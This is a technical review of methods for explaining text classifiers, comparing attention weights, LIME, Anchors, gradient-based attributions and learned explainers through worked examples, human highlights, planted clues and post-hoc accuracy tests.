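| slow | 0.2 | −3 | −0.6 | −0.9 | −0.52 |
| but | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.08 |
| superb | 0.3 | +4 | +1.2 | +1.8 | +1.26 |

The output is 0.6, so the model classifies the review as positive. The word "but" has the highest attention weight, although it adds nothing to the score. "Slow" also has a positive attention weight, although it lowers the score. LIME ranks "superb" first and gives "slow" a clearly negative coefficient.

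LIME's small negative coefficient for "but" reflects an indirect effect of the word, not sampling noise. When the placeholder replaces "but", it takes less attention than "but" did, so the other two words get more and the output rises from 0.6 to 0.75. The gradient theorem includes this effect through the term rₜ − f(x), but the LIME theorem's formula omits it. The LIME proof drops the change in the attention total because it is negligible at each position, but these small errors can add up over all positions to something as large as the coefficients.

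A three-word example can't test a theorem about long texts. Lopardo and colleagues compared their formula with the official LIME code on a full test set of film reviews and found an average error of 0.808, with a standard deviation of 0.219. The error is the length of the vector of differences over all the words in a review. It is hard to say whether 0.808 is small without knowing the typical length of the coefficient vectors, though the match looked close on the one review they plotted.

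### How far the one-layer result carries

The proof assumes that all tokens in the text are distinct. The experiments include reviews with repeated words, and Lopardo and colleagues conjecture that the result holds as long as no word takes up much of the text. They also treat words and tokens as the same thing, although BERT can split a word into several tokens.

The model's architecture is a more serious limit. It has only one layer, no non-linear steps apart from the attention itself, and no skip connections, which let information bypass attention by copying a layer's input to its output. Lopardo and colleagues expect skip connections to be easy to add to the analysis because they are linear. More layers would be harder to add because approximation errors can accumulate across layers.

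A classifier with six layers and six heads reached 82.22% accuracy on film reviews. On one review, the correlation between LIME's coefficients and the first layer's mean attention was −0.424, but it rose to 0.672 when the coefficients were replaced by their absolute values. The review was negative, so many of the words with high attention presumably had negative coefficients. This is only one text, but it shows that an apparent disagreement between LIME and attention can depend heavily on whether the coefficients' signs are kept.

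Lopardo and colleagues conclude in their paper that post-hoc methods give more useful insights than attention weights alone. Their January 2025 slides end more cautiously, with "no clear recommended choice". For the one-layer model, the case against raw attention is strong because the output is a known sum and the weights leave out one factor in every term. The case for LIME is weaker because its coefficients also depend on the placeholder.

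### The dispute of 2019

The argument over attention began with experiments on recurrent models. In *Attention Is Not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace argued that attention explains a prediction only if the weights correlate with other measures of importance and very different weights would lead to a different prediction. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) reviews the dispute and the large literature that followed.

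To test the first requirement, Jain and Wallace compared attention with gradients and with leave-one-out scores, which measure how the output changes when one word is removed, and found weak correlations. To test the second, they kept the trained classifier but changed its attention weights, either by shuffling them or by searching for weights that focused on other words. Predictions mostly stayed the same, except in some cases where the classifier relied on a few highly indicative tokens. They concluded that attention weights are not an explanation.

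In the sum f(x) = Σₜ αₜrₜ, if all the r's are similar, every set of weights gives nearly the same output. Such similarity is plausible in an LSTM, where each vector contains information from much of the surrounding text. Consistent with this, Bibal and colleagues report that Tutek and Šnajder found all input tokens to have roughly the same influence on the prediction. When Mohankumar and colleagues shuffled attention weights on a wider range of tasks, the output again changed little. They also found that their models often gave a lot of attention to punctuation.

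Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in the same year with *Attention Is Not Not Explanation*. They accepted the first experiment but rejected the second. An attention layer computes its weights from the same vectors that it averages, and training adjusts the rest of the network to those weights, so replacing them after training produces something that is no longer a trained attention model. They argued that a fair test has to train a whole model towards different weights, and proposed a way to do so. They also objected to requiring a unique explanation, since several explanations of one prediction can be equally faithful and attention can be one explanation among several.

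The objection about retraining is fair if the question is whether attention mechanisms in general learn anything useful. It is weaker if the goal is to explain one particular classifier, because a retrained model is a different model. The original experiment still shows that the first model's output barely depended on its attention weights.

Later theoretical work has found accurate transformers with uninformative attention. Lopardo and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues of transformers that recognise correctly nested brackets, in which the attention pattern of a single layer could be nearly random without much loss of accuracy. They also cite Cui and colleagues, who trained a small transformer to count how often each symbol occurs in a sequence. Training could end in two very different solutions, and in one the attention weights hardly depended on what the symbols were. These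 tasks are artificial, but the results show that good performance doesn't guarantee meaningful weights.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), Serrano and Smith took trained text classifiers and erased the vectors that the attention layer averages, starting with those that attention ranked highest. Unlike LIME, this leaves the input text intact. According to Bibal and colleagues, erasing the vectors that attention ranked highest changed the classifier's decision less often than erasing those that gradient-based methods ranked highest. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance and not a fail-safe one.

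"Slow but superb" behaves the same way. If one erases "but", the word with the most attention, and rescales the other weights to add up to 1, the output is 1.2 and the classifier still labels the review positive. Erasing "superb" instead gives −0.86, which changes the label to negative. Erasing words in order of attention would therefore take two erasures to change the decision, although erasing "superb" alone is enough.

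This evidence is better than a low correlation between two explainers because it measures what happens to the classifier, but it comes from particular architectures. Bibal and colleagues cite Vashishth and colleagues, who argued that whether attention weights explain a model's reasoning depends on the task. For single-sequence inputs, as in sentiment classification, they found that attention acts much like a gate that scales each vector, and that its weights don't explain the model's reasoning.

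### Do explainers agree with one another?

Researchers have kept using Jain and Wallace's first test because it needs no human annotations and works with any pair of explainers. Lai and colleagues used a version of it to compare the ten most important words across methods and across models, measuring overlap as Jaccard similarity. On Yelp reviews, two linear classifiers with different penalties had an overlap of 0.76 when each was explained by its own coefficients. An LSTM and BERT, each explained by attention, had an overlap of 0.21, or about three or four shared words out of ten.

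LIME and a related method, SHAP, tended to select more similar words for two different models than the models' built-in measures did. Some of this similarity may come from LIME itself, which fits the same kind of linear model to every classifier. Consistency alone doesn't count in favour of post-hoc methods, because a faithful explainer should select different words when two classifiers use different words.

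In one example, attention and LIME each pick ten words to explain a classifier's prediction for a favourable review of a burrito restaurant. When the classifier is an LSTM, the two methods share five words: "always", "fresh", "ingredients", "quick" and "favorite". When it is BERT, they share only "enough". BERT's attention words include a full stop and omit "fresh" and "favorite", both of which LIME picked.

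Neely and colleagues ran the comparison on a larger scale, with a bidirectional LSTM and with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. They used two sets of film reviews (IMDb and SST-2), two natural language inference datasets (MNLI and SNLI), and a set of Quora question pairs for detecting duplicates. They trained each model three times and explained 500 test examples per run. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of token pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.2 means that two rankings agree on 60% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

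The table shows how well LIME's ranking matched those from attention and from integrated gradients. Integrated gradients is a method that adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the actual text.

| Dataset | LSTM: LIME and attention | LSTM: LIME and integrated gradients | DistilBERT: LIME and attention | DistilBERT: LIME and integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
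| SST-2 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| MNLI | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Quora | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| SNLI | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.15 |

On the LSTM, attention's correlation with the five post-hoc methods in the study never exceeded 0.32, while LIME and integrated gradients agreed fairly well with each other on film reviews. From these results alone, one might conclude, as Jain and Wallace did, that attention is the method at fault.

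The DistilBERT results undermine that argument. The post-hoc methods hardly agreed with each other either. LIME agreed more with attention than with integrated gradients on three of the five datasets, and more with attention than with DeepLIFT, another gradient-based method, on all five. Correlations were moderate only between methods that share most of their calculations. Low agreement with LIME would therefore disqualify integrated gradients and DeepLIFT as well as attention.

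Neely and colleagues recommend that researchers stop using rank correlation to evaluate attention. When two explainers disagree, the correlation can't show which one is wrong, or whether both are, and agreement doesn't prove that either is right, since two methods can share a flaw. They also question whether there is a single correct ranking of words by importance. If two words together make a hypothesis contradict its premise, there may be no fact about which matters more.

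Rank correlation also counts every pair of tokens equally, including the many pairs in which neither token matters. For one sentence from SST-2, the explainers' heatmaps looked similar and nearly all highlighted "technically", yet the average τ was 0.01. Neely and colleagues also cite work by Krishna and colleagues that found widespread disagreement even when comparing only the top few words.

The weakness of the test matters when judging proposed improvements to attention. Mohankumar and colleagues changed how an LSTM is trained so that its vectors became less alike, and reported that attention then correlated better with integrated gradients, as expected if similar vectors were the problem. But a higher correlation shows only that attention has become more like integrated gradients, which may not make it more faithful.

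### Attention multiplied by its gradient

The one-layer model suggests a direct repair, which is to put back the missing factor. The usual way is to multiply each attention weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight:

scoreₜ = αₜ × ∂f/∂αₜ.

The gradient measures how much the output would change if the attention weight on token t increased slightly. In the one-layer model with a single head, ∂f/∂αₜ is exactly rₜ, so the score is αₜrₜ, the token's contribution to the output. For "Slow but superb", the scores are −0.6, 0 and +1.2. They add up to the output of 0.6, rank "superb" first, and correctly show that "slow" counts against the prediction. They also match LIME's coefficients to within about 0.1.

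Unlike LIME, this method needs no altered copies of the text. It runs the classifier once and adds one backward pass to compute gradients, so it keeps most of attention's speed advantage. However, it needs access to the model's internals and takes more than reading off weights the model already computes. Because it uses gradients, it is partly a post-hoc explanation, so a result in its favour does not show that raw attention weights are good explanations.

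A simpler fix, developed in *Attention Is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi et al., 2020), multiplies each weight by the length of the value vector. This lowers the score of a heavily attended token whose value vector is close to zero. However, a length has no sign, so the score can't show that "slow" and "superb" push the classifier in opposite directions. A long value vector may also have no effect on the output if the final layer is insensitive to its direction.

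In deeper models, multiplying by the gradient solves only part of the problem. The gradient accounts for everything computed after the attention weight, including later layers, but it doesn't undo the mixing in earlier layers, so a score at the position of "good" may still reflect "not". The experimenter must still choose which layers to use and how to combine the heads, and must now decide whether to combine them before or after multiplying. For example, if one head gives a word +0.5 and another gives it −0.5, the mean is zero and the maximum is 0.5.

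The score is also a local estimate. It treats each weight as if it could change alone, although the weights must add up to 1, so it misses the dilution effect that gave "but" a small negative coefficient. Taking the gradient with respect to the raw attention score aₜ instead includes that effect and gives αₜ(rₜ − f(x)) in the one-layer model. The three words then score −0.72, −0.30 and +1.02, which makes "but" clearly negative. Two versions of "attention with gradients" can therefore disagree about the same word in a model with one layer and one head.

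## Comparing the chosen words with human highlights and planted clues

Agreement between explainers can't show which one is right, so researchers have looked for an outside standard. Some use words that people marked as justifying the label. Others plant a clue in the training data so that they know in advance which words the classifier needs. Thorne and colleagues used the first approach to compare LIME, Anchors and attention.

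### LIME, Anchors and attention on inference pairs

The highlights come from *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018), which extends SNLI, a dataset of 570,000 premise–hypothesis pairs. Crowdworkers saw a pair with its correct label, highlighted the words they considered essential to the label, and then wrote an explanation that had to reuse at least half of those words. For example, "Children smiling and waving at a camera" and "The kids are frowning" contradict each other, so a worker might mark "smiling" and "frowning". Contradictions needed at least one highlighted word in each sentence, entailments needed at least one in the premise, and neutral pairs could have highlights only in the hypothesis. Three workers annotated each test pair, and Thorne and colleagues counted a word as highlighted if any of them had marked it.

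Their classifier works as follows:

1. An LSTM reads the premise and the hypothesis separately and produces a vector for each token.
2. A small network transforms these vectors. The dot product of a premise token's vector with a hypothesis token's vector is the raw attention score for those two tokens. It can't be negative, because the network sets negative values to zero.
3. Each hypothesis token's attention weight is its score with the last premise token, divided by the sum of such scores over the hypothesis. The premise tokens get their weights from the last hypothesis token in the same way.
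4. A final network predicts the label from the attended encodings of the two sentences.

Thorne and colleagues chose words by passing the attention scores through tanh, which maps non-negative numbers into the range from 0 to 1, and keeping every token whose resulting score reached a threshold τ.

The printed formula for step 4 gives the final network only the last vector of each sentence, multiplied by the last token's weight. If the formula is exact, the weights on earlier tokens affect the prediction only through the division in step 3, which would make them poor explanations for a reason that doesn't apply to ordinary attention. But the notation may be imprecise.

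Thorne and colleagues also trained versions of the classifier with up to three extra penalties (regularizers), meant to bring attention closer to what people highlight. The approach is called multiple instance learning, because the model learns to label single items (tokens) from labels on whole groups (sentence pairs). If p and h are the lists of attention weights over the premise and the hypothesis, the penalties for one pair are

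R₁ = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ − Σⱼ hⱼ log hⱼ,

R₂ = (max p − t)² + (max h − 1)²,

R₃ = (min p)² + (min h)²,

where t is 0 for neutral pairs and 1 for all others. R₁ is an entropy and is largest when the weights are spread evenly. R₂ pushes one token in each sentence towards a weight of 1, except in the premises of neutral pairs. R₃ pushes at least one weight in each sentence towards 0. None of the penalties uses the highlights, but t builds in the annotation rule for neutral pairs, which LIME and Anchors had no access to. The target for neutral premises is also impossible to reach. Weights that add up to 1 can't all be close to 0, so the nearest the model can get is to spread them evenly, and R₁ penalises exactly that.

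Thorne and colleagues applied LIME and Anchors to the classifier trained without penalties. They ran each method twice per pair, once altering the premise and once altering the hypothesis. For comparison, they also trained a supervised tagger on the human highlights. The table gives their results as percentages and adds recall and F1 for marking every word.

| Explainer | Seconds per pair | Premise: F1 | Hypothesis: F1 | Premise: precision | Premise: recall | Hypothesis: precision | Hypothesis: recall |
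|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, no penalties | 0.01 | 19.56 | 39.89 | 19.96 | 19.67 | 46.70 | 34.92 |
| Attention with R₁ | – | 16.12 | 46.01 | 16.59 | 15.67 | 50.02 | 42.44 |
| Attention with R₂ and R₃ | – | 19.13 | 51.00 | 18.19 | 20.18 | 51.29 | 50.73 |
| Attention with all three | – | 22.18 | 57.78 | 19.23 | 26.21 | 53.38 | 62.97 |
| LIME | 64 | 53.72 | 61.58 | 60.56 | 48.28 | 57.04 | 66.92 |
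| Anchors | 10 | 27.14 | 58.03 | 42.06 | 20.04 | 53.12 | 63.94 |
| Supervised tagger | 0.02 | 55.70 | 65.41 | 86.91 | 40.98 | 81.16 | 54.79 |
| Every word marked | – | 31.2 | 52.1 | 18.5 | 100 | 35.2 | 100 |

If every word is marked, as a trivial baseline, F1 is 2P/(1 + P), where P is the precision. Among the explainers that were not given human highlights, only LIME beats this baseline on the premise. On the hypothesis, LIME is ahead by a few points, and Anchors and fully regularized attention are only 0.25 points apart. Plain attention is twelve points below the baseline.

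Choosing words at random would give the same precision, on average, as marking every word, which is 18.5% in the premise and 35.2% in the hypothesis. In the premise, attention's precision was barely higher, at 19.96%, and the penalties did not help. In the hypothesis, its precision was well above random, at 46.70%, and its F1 was low mainly because it chose too few words.

### How fair the comparison was

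The scores depend heavily on the choice of threshold. The one used for plain attention was far from the best for F1, since a threshold of zero would have selected every word and scored about 52%. This is despite Thorne and colleagues using the development data to set the attention model's hyperparameters and favouring models with a high F1 on the hypothesis, while LIME and Anchors ran with default or recommended settings. Some of the 22-point gap between attention and LIME on the hypothesis therefore comes from the threshold rather than from how attention ranks words. Thorne and colleagues also don't explain how they turned LIME's signed coefficients into a set of words, and their method could have an effect of similar size.

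Neutral pairs, about a third of the data, complicate the premise scores because annotators could not highlight anything in their premises, so any word an explainer picks there counts as a mistake. If LIME had picked as many premise words for neutral pairs as for the rest, at most two thirds of its picks could have been right. To reach its precision of 60.56%, it would then have needed about 91% on the other pairs, which is hard to believe given its 57.04% on the hypothesis. Either LIME picked few words in neutral premises or the scoring treated those pairs differently. The paper doesn't say which, so LIME's large lead on the premise is less secure than it looks.

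The near tie on the hypothesis has a different problem, because the two methods explain different classifiers. Regularized attention explains the model trained with the penalties, while Anchors explains the one trained without them. A developer with a finished classifier can run LIME or Anchors on it, but would have to retrain it to get the better attention weights. The comparison is more useful to someone still designing a system. Attention with penalties came within four points of LIME on the hypothesis and explained a prediction thousands of times faster.

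Two later accounts of the experiment contain errors. Lopardo and colleagues mistakenly describe it as a test of predictions. Bibal and colleagues report only that LIME gave good explanations where attention could not, which fits the results for the premise better than those for the hypothesis. However, their overview lists the architecture as an LSTM-CRF, which was the supervised tagger. LIME explained the plain LSTM classifier with attention.

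### What agreement with people can show

Overlap with highlights measures whether an explanation is plausible, and SNLI shows why a faithful one might score badly. Camburu and colleagues cite a study by Gururangan and colleagues in which a classifier given only the hypothesis got 67% of the labels right. Certain words help predict the label. "Nobody" and "sleeping" appear mostly in contradictions, and "outdoors" mostly in entailments. If a classifier labeled a pair a contradiction because the hypothesis contained "sleeping", regardless of the premise, a faithful explanation would mark "sleeping" and nothing in the premise. But the annotators had to mark at least one premise word in every contradiction, so this explanation would have a premise recall of zero.

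Anchors' recall on the premise may be low partly because the hypothesis largely determines the prediction. If so, most changes to the premise don't change the label, and a very short anchor is enough. Thorne and colleagues instead take the low recall as a sign that Anchors agreed with what the model attended to. That doesn't follow, because two explainers can each find a fifth of the highlights without choosing the same words.

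The supervised tagger, by contrast, had the best F1 on both sentences but gave little insight into any particular pair. It tended to mark words that are common in highlights, such as "man", "woman" and "dog", instead of the words that mattered in that pair. Thorne and colleagues found that most of these common words were not among those that earlier studies had linked to the labels.

People can also judge explanations directly. Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019), in *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, trained film-review classifiers with attention over whole sentences and highlighted the three sentences with the most weight. For 166 correctly classified reviews, crowdworkers saw two highlighted versions and judged which better supported the classification. They preferred the sentences chosen by attention for 57% of reviews and three random sentences for 16%. When ordinary attention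 was compared with a second classifier, whose sentence weights were trained on human highlights, they preferred the second classifier's sentences for 43% of reviews and ordinary attention's for 20%. The remaining reviews in each comparison were ties.

On reviews that both classifiers got wrong, the second classifier tended to highlight sentences supporting the wrong label, while ordinary attention more often highlighted sentences supporting the right one. Strout and colleagues call this analysis too small to be conclusive. Still, it raises the question of how much weight to give the judges' preference, since a user who sees only convincing support for a wrong label is less likely to notice the error. The study did not include LIME or Anchors.

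Human judgement and tests on the model can also give different results on whether a change improves an explainer. *Double Trouble* (2021) describes a version of LIME that replaces words with ones predicted by BERT instead of deleting them. This version consistently did better than standard LIME on tests that remove the top-ranked words and retrain the classifier, but not in comparisons with human annotations.

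### Clues planted in the training data

Experimenters who control the training data can avoid relying on human judgement. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) randomly labelled 12,000 beer reviews as positive or negative. They then changed every article to "the" in the reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. Nothing else in the text could predict the label. A bidirectional LSTM with attention reached over 97% accuracy, so it must have used the articles.

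Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention. Over eleven training runs, their average share of the attention was 10.3%. A user looking at the weights would have had little chance of finding the clue.

In a second experiment, the articles in one half of each review depended on the label, while those in the other half did not. When the informative articles came first, they received an average of 15.9% of the attention across repeated training runs, with a standard deviation of 25.7 points. One trained model attended only to them, but given this variation, that result was mostly due to chance. When the informative articles came second, they received 12.0% of the attention on average, about the same as the uninformative ones.

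Zhou and colleagues conclude that attention can hardly serve as a measure of word importance. The weights might still describe the model's last step correctly, because an LSTM's vectors also reflect neighbouring words, so the clue is available at many positions besides the articles. But even a correct description of that step does not help a developer who wants to know which words to remove from the data.

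Zhou and colleagues tested LIME only on images. The closest counterpart for text is *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021), which compared LIME with several gradient methods. It did not test Anchors or attention weights, although its LSTM had an attention layer.

They used two sets of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDb, and a set of Wikipedia comments with toxicity labels. To each they added 20% more examples containing one of three kinds of clue:

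- *Single token.* One of two invented tokens appears in the text and determines the label.
- *Token in context.* The invented token determines the label only if a further special token is also present.
- *Ordered pair.* Both invented tokens appear, and whichever comes first determines the label.

The longer clues imitate a known problem in which classifiers trained on IMDb reviews learn to rely on ratings such as "3 out of 10", where the "3" means nothing by itself. For these clues, Bastings and colleagues also inserted single special tokens into ordinary examples without changing the labels, so that a special token alone would not mark an example as artificial.

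They then checked that the classifiers used the clues. On test sets where every text contained a clue, the classifiers were right at least 99.7% of the time. Classifiers trained on the original data were right 50% of the time on the same texts, so the rest of the text did not help predict the label.

The score is the share of clue tokens among an explainer's top k words, with k set to one for single-token clues and two for longer ones. The table averages the results over the three datasets. LIME uses 3,000 altered copies and an unknown-word placeholder, and the gradient row uses the length of each token's gradient. Integrated gradients starts from a zero vector for the LSTM and a mask token for BERT.

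| Explainer | LSTM: single token | LSTM: in context | LSTM: ordered pair | BERT: single token | BERT: in context | BERT: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Gradient | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

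LIME is the only method in the table that did well on both classifiers, though it was not the best on either. The plain gradient was almost perfect on BERT and takes far less compute than LIME, but it missed about half of the longer clues on the LSTM. A ranking of explainers from one architecture can therefore be badly wrong for another.

Precision also doesn't show how badly LIME sometimes failed on the longer clues. On IMDb reviews with the in-context clue, LIME had a precision of 0.77 for BERT, but a user would have had to read 97 words down the ranking, on average, to find both tokens, compared with two for the gradient. This is because LIME often ranked one token at the top and the other far below it.

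The settings mattered as much as the choice of method. For the in-context clue in SST-2, LIME's precision on BERT was 0.88 when it replaced words with the unknown-word token, 0.62 with the mask token and 0.63 with deletion. Bastings and colleagues suggest that the unknown-word token works better because it occurs during BERT's training on the task and the mask token does not. For gradients, averaging the components of each token's gradient instead of taking its length reduced precision on BERT from nearly 1 to about 0.4. These figures come from one training run per classifier, so small differences between methods mean little.

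Planted clues also make the test easier than explaining real classifications, because the invented tokens occur nowhere else in the language and predict the label perfectly. An explainer that misses them is unlikely to do well on subtler patterns, but finding them doesn't guarantee that it will.

### Mosaics of labelled sentences

A test can also use natural words if the experimenter knows roughly where the evidence should be. Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues (2024), in *TextFocus*, joined sentences with different labels into one text, which they call a mosaic. Half of its sentences belong to a target class and half to other classes. An explainer asked about the target class should give positive scores to words in the target sentences and negative scores to words in the others. The TextFocus score is the share of all scores, by size, that falls on the correct side, after dividing each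 sentence's scores by its length. (The printed formulas leave out the absolute values that this calculation needs.)

For example, suppose the target class is positive and an explainer scores the invented mosaic "A superb cast. A dull script." by giving "superb" +0.6, "dull" −0.3 and "script" +0.1. The first two scores have the correct sign and the third does not. Because the sentences are equally long, the result is 0.9/1.0 = 0.9.

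Mariotti and colleagues used only sentences that a DistilBERT classifier had labelled correctly. They tested LIME, integrated gradients and four other gradient methods, but neither Anchors nor attention. On SST-2, integrated gradients averaged 0.918 and LIME 0.902; on IMDb, 0.830 and 0.852; and on a set of tweets labelled by emotion, 0.943 and 0.845. The other four methods scored about 0.5, as random scores would. As a check, they also gave the classifier random weights, and integrated gradients fell from 0.91 to 0.51.

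Raw attention would also score 0.5 on the two sets of film reviews, however good the classifier was, because attention weights are the same whichever class is being explained. If 70% of the length-adjusted attention falls on the positive sentences, the score is 0.7 with positive as the target and 0.3 with negative, and the two scores always average 0.5. The test would therefore not show whether attention was concentrated on the right words.

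Similar caution applies to the near-random results for the four gradient methods. Mariotti and colleagues needed scores with a sign, so they averaged the components of the plain gradient, and that version did badly on BERT's planted clues. The version that did well on those clues uses the gradient's length, which is never negative and would have the same problem as attention in a two-class mosaic.

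The method also assumes that all the evidence in a sentence agrees with its label. A positive review that criticises the script contains negative evidence, and an explainer loses points for identifying it. LIME's 0.85 on the long IMDb reviews may therefore be closer to the achievable maximum than it looks.

### Preferences for certain positions and words

An explainer may favour some positions or words regardless of what the classifier does. To measure this, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained BERT and the newer ModernBERT on meaningless sequences with random labels. One dataset consisted only of full stops and commas, and another mixed "table", "the" and full stops. No word in these texts is a correct choice, so an unbiased explainer should spread its top-ranked words evenly over positions. They compared LIME, a version of SHAP and four gradient methods,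 again without attention or Anchors.

Bias was measured as how far each method's top choices were from an even spread, on a scale from 0 to 1, over ten training runs. On BERT, the plain gradient had the strongest position bias, between 0.39 and 0.53 on the three artificial datasets, compared with 0.15 to 0.24 for LIME. ModernBERT had less position bias than BERT on average but more bias towards particular words. The explainer that differed most from the others was usually also the most biased, which is some reason to distrust an outlier.

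Kamp and colleagues attribute the bias mainly to the explainers. The artificial data can't quite establish that, since a classifier trained on random labels may pick up arbitrary preferences, and an explainer that reported them would be accurate. These classifiers also predicted at chance level, so we can learn little from their explanations about a classifier that has learned its task.

A second experiment used classifiers with F1 scores above 0.98 at telling whether a three-sentence text described causes and effects. Kamp and colleagues put the same three sentences in every possible order, so that an unbiased explainer would choose each position equally often. Explanations of BERT's predictions slightly favoured the last sentence. LIME was the most consistent method across training runs, and on ModernBERT it had almost no position bias for causal texts (0.01, compared with 0.11 for SHAP).

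An explainer that prefers certain words could overlap more or less with human highlights because of that preference, whichever classifier it explains. On e-SNLI, for example, an explainer that favoured nouns might score higher, just as the supervised tagger did.

Kamp and colleagues also checked whether sufficiency and comprehensiveness would reveal the plain gradient's strong bias on the artificial data. Both scores were close to zero for all six methods, because the predictions hardly changed no matter which word was kept or removed.

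## Testing the chosen words on the original classifier

Human highlights and planted clues both require extra preparation: annotators for one, altered training data for the other. A third kind of test requires neither, because it gives the chosen words back to the classifier that made the prediction. It takes three runs of the classifier per text:

1. Run the classifier on the full text x, and record the predicted label ŷ and its probability p(ŷ | x).
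2. Delete or mask everything except the chosen words r, run the same classifier on what remains, and record its label and p(ŷ | r).
3. Delete or mask only the chosen words, run it again, and record p(ŷ | x∖r).

Post-hoc accuracy is the share of texts on which the labels from steps 1 and 2 are the same. The two scores from DeYoung and colleagues use the probabilities:

sufficiency = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | r),

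comprehensiveness = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x∖r).

If the chosen words are enough for the prediction, sufficiency is close to zero or negative. If the prediction depends on them, comprehensiveness is high.

The classifier labeled the earlier review, "Brilliant cast, gorgeous sets, and still it bored me", as "positive" with probability 0.80. The table reuses the three explainers from that example and adds invented probabilities for step 3.

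| Explainer | Chosen words | "Positive", chosen words only | "Positive", chosen words removed | Same label from the chosen words | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | brilliant, gorgeous | 0.97 | 0.15 | yes | −0.17 | 0.65 |
| B | still, bored | 0.10 | 0.93 | no | 0.70 | −0.13 |
| C | and, it | 0.45 | 0.78 | no | 0.35 | 0.02 |

On this one text, post-hoc accuracy is 100% for A and 0% for B and C. A's sufficiency is negative because the classifier is more confident without the complaint at the end of the review. B's comprehensiveness is negative for the same reason, since B selected the complaint. B and C have the same post-hoc accuracy but differ on the other two scores.

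Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can also conflict when a text contains more evidence than the classifier needs. The rule-based classifier from earlier outputs 1 if a text contains both "not" and "bad", or both "very" and "good". "Not bad at all, and the soup was very good" contains both pairs. An explanation that picks "not" and "bad" is therefore sufficient but not comprehensive, because the classifier outputs 1 whether those two words are kept alone or removed.

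| Chosen words | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| very, good | 0 | 0 |
| not, good | 1 | 1 |
| not, bad, very, good | 0 | 1 |

Anchors would return one of the two complete pairs, which gets the best possible score for sufficiency and the worst for comprehensiveness. If LIME is limited to two words, it could choose "not" and "good", which get the opposite scores. With four words, LIME gets a perfect score on both measures.

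These tests somewhat favor LIME. It fits its coefficients to the classifier's output on copies of the text with words missing, and the tests score it on more copies of that kind, whereas attention weights come from one run on the intact text. Copies with missing words can also be unlike anything in the training data, which affects all three scores.

### Ten words from a film review

Chen and colleagues devised post-hoc accuracy to test their own explainer, L2X, a neural network trained on many texts to pick k words from any one of them. They train it to maximise the mutual information between the chosen words and the classifier's output, that is, how much the words reduce uncertainty about the output. Because this is too hard to compute directly, they train a second network to predict the classifier's output from the chosen words, and adjust L2X's choices to improve those predictions. Once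 trained, L2X explains a text in a single pass.

The main text experiment used a convolutional network that scans a review in windows of three words and keeps the strongest response from each of its 250 filters. When given only the ten words L2X chose, with zeros in place of the rest, the network made the same prediction as it had from the full review on over 90% of IMDB test reviews. This network may be an easy case, since a few phrases can largely determine its prediction. A different classifier, built from two layers of LSTMs, repeated its prediction on about 84% of reviews when given one chosen sentence from each. Chen and colleagues reported no IMDB scores for LIME, attention or ten random words, so there is no baseline for the 90% result.

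In their human test of 500 reviews, adjacent words such as "not good at all" stayed together. Chen and colleagues point out that the test's accuracy of 84.4% is higher than the 83.3% an earlier study found for people reading whole reviews. This comparison is not enough to conclude that ten words are better than a whole review, because some judges answered "neutral" and it is unclear from the paper whether those answers were counted as errors or excluded.

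Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *An Additive Instance-wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation*, compared L2X and LIME with a new explainer, AIM. Like LIME, AIM gives each word a weight in a linear model of the classifier. Like L2X, it learns from the whole dataset. It also learns which altered copies to sample, favouring those that preserve the prediction. The table gives post-hoc accuracy, in percent, for ten chosen words. The hate-speech task here has two classes, "normal" and "hateful or offensive".

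| Dataset | Classifier | AIM | L2X | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | recurrent | 99.62 | 84.80 | 79.00 |
| HateXplain posts | transformer layer on an LSTM | 92.98 | 75.32 | 80.56 |
| AG News topics | convolutional | 97.92 | 90.13 | 86.64 |

L2X beat LIME on two datasets and lost on the third, but another result in the paper suggests that LIME ran with an unsuitable setting. Vo and colleagues also used each explainer to pick ten words that support a particular class, and checked whether the classifier predicted that class from them. AIM succeeded on over 98% of IMDB reviews for either class. LIME succeeded on 50.02% for one class and 50.48% for the other, as one would expect if its words had no connection to the chosen class.

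LIME should do much better than that. With two classes, its coefficients for one are the negatives of its coefficients for the other, so the sign of a word's coefficient shows which class the word supports. The most likely explanation is that the experiment ranked words by the absolute size of their coefficients and ignored the signs. If so, some of the ten words in the main comparison were evidence against the prediction, and LIME's reported post-hoc accuracy is too low.

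Vo and colleagues also asked 30 university students to judge the sentiment of 50 reviews from ten words of each. Students could answer that the words were neutral or that they couldn't decide. The reported accuracy excludes those answers, but the last column counts them as failures. Its figures are approximate because the paper averages accuracy over participants.

| Explainer | Accuracy, neutral answers excluded | Neutral answers | Correct share of all answers |
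|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 90.10% | 8.41% | about 83% |
| L2X | 83.03% | 12.22% | about 73% |
| LIME | 84.13% | 19.22% | about 68% |

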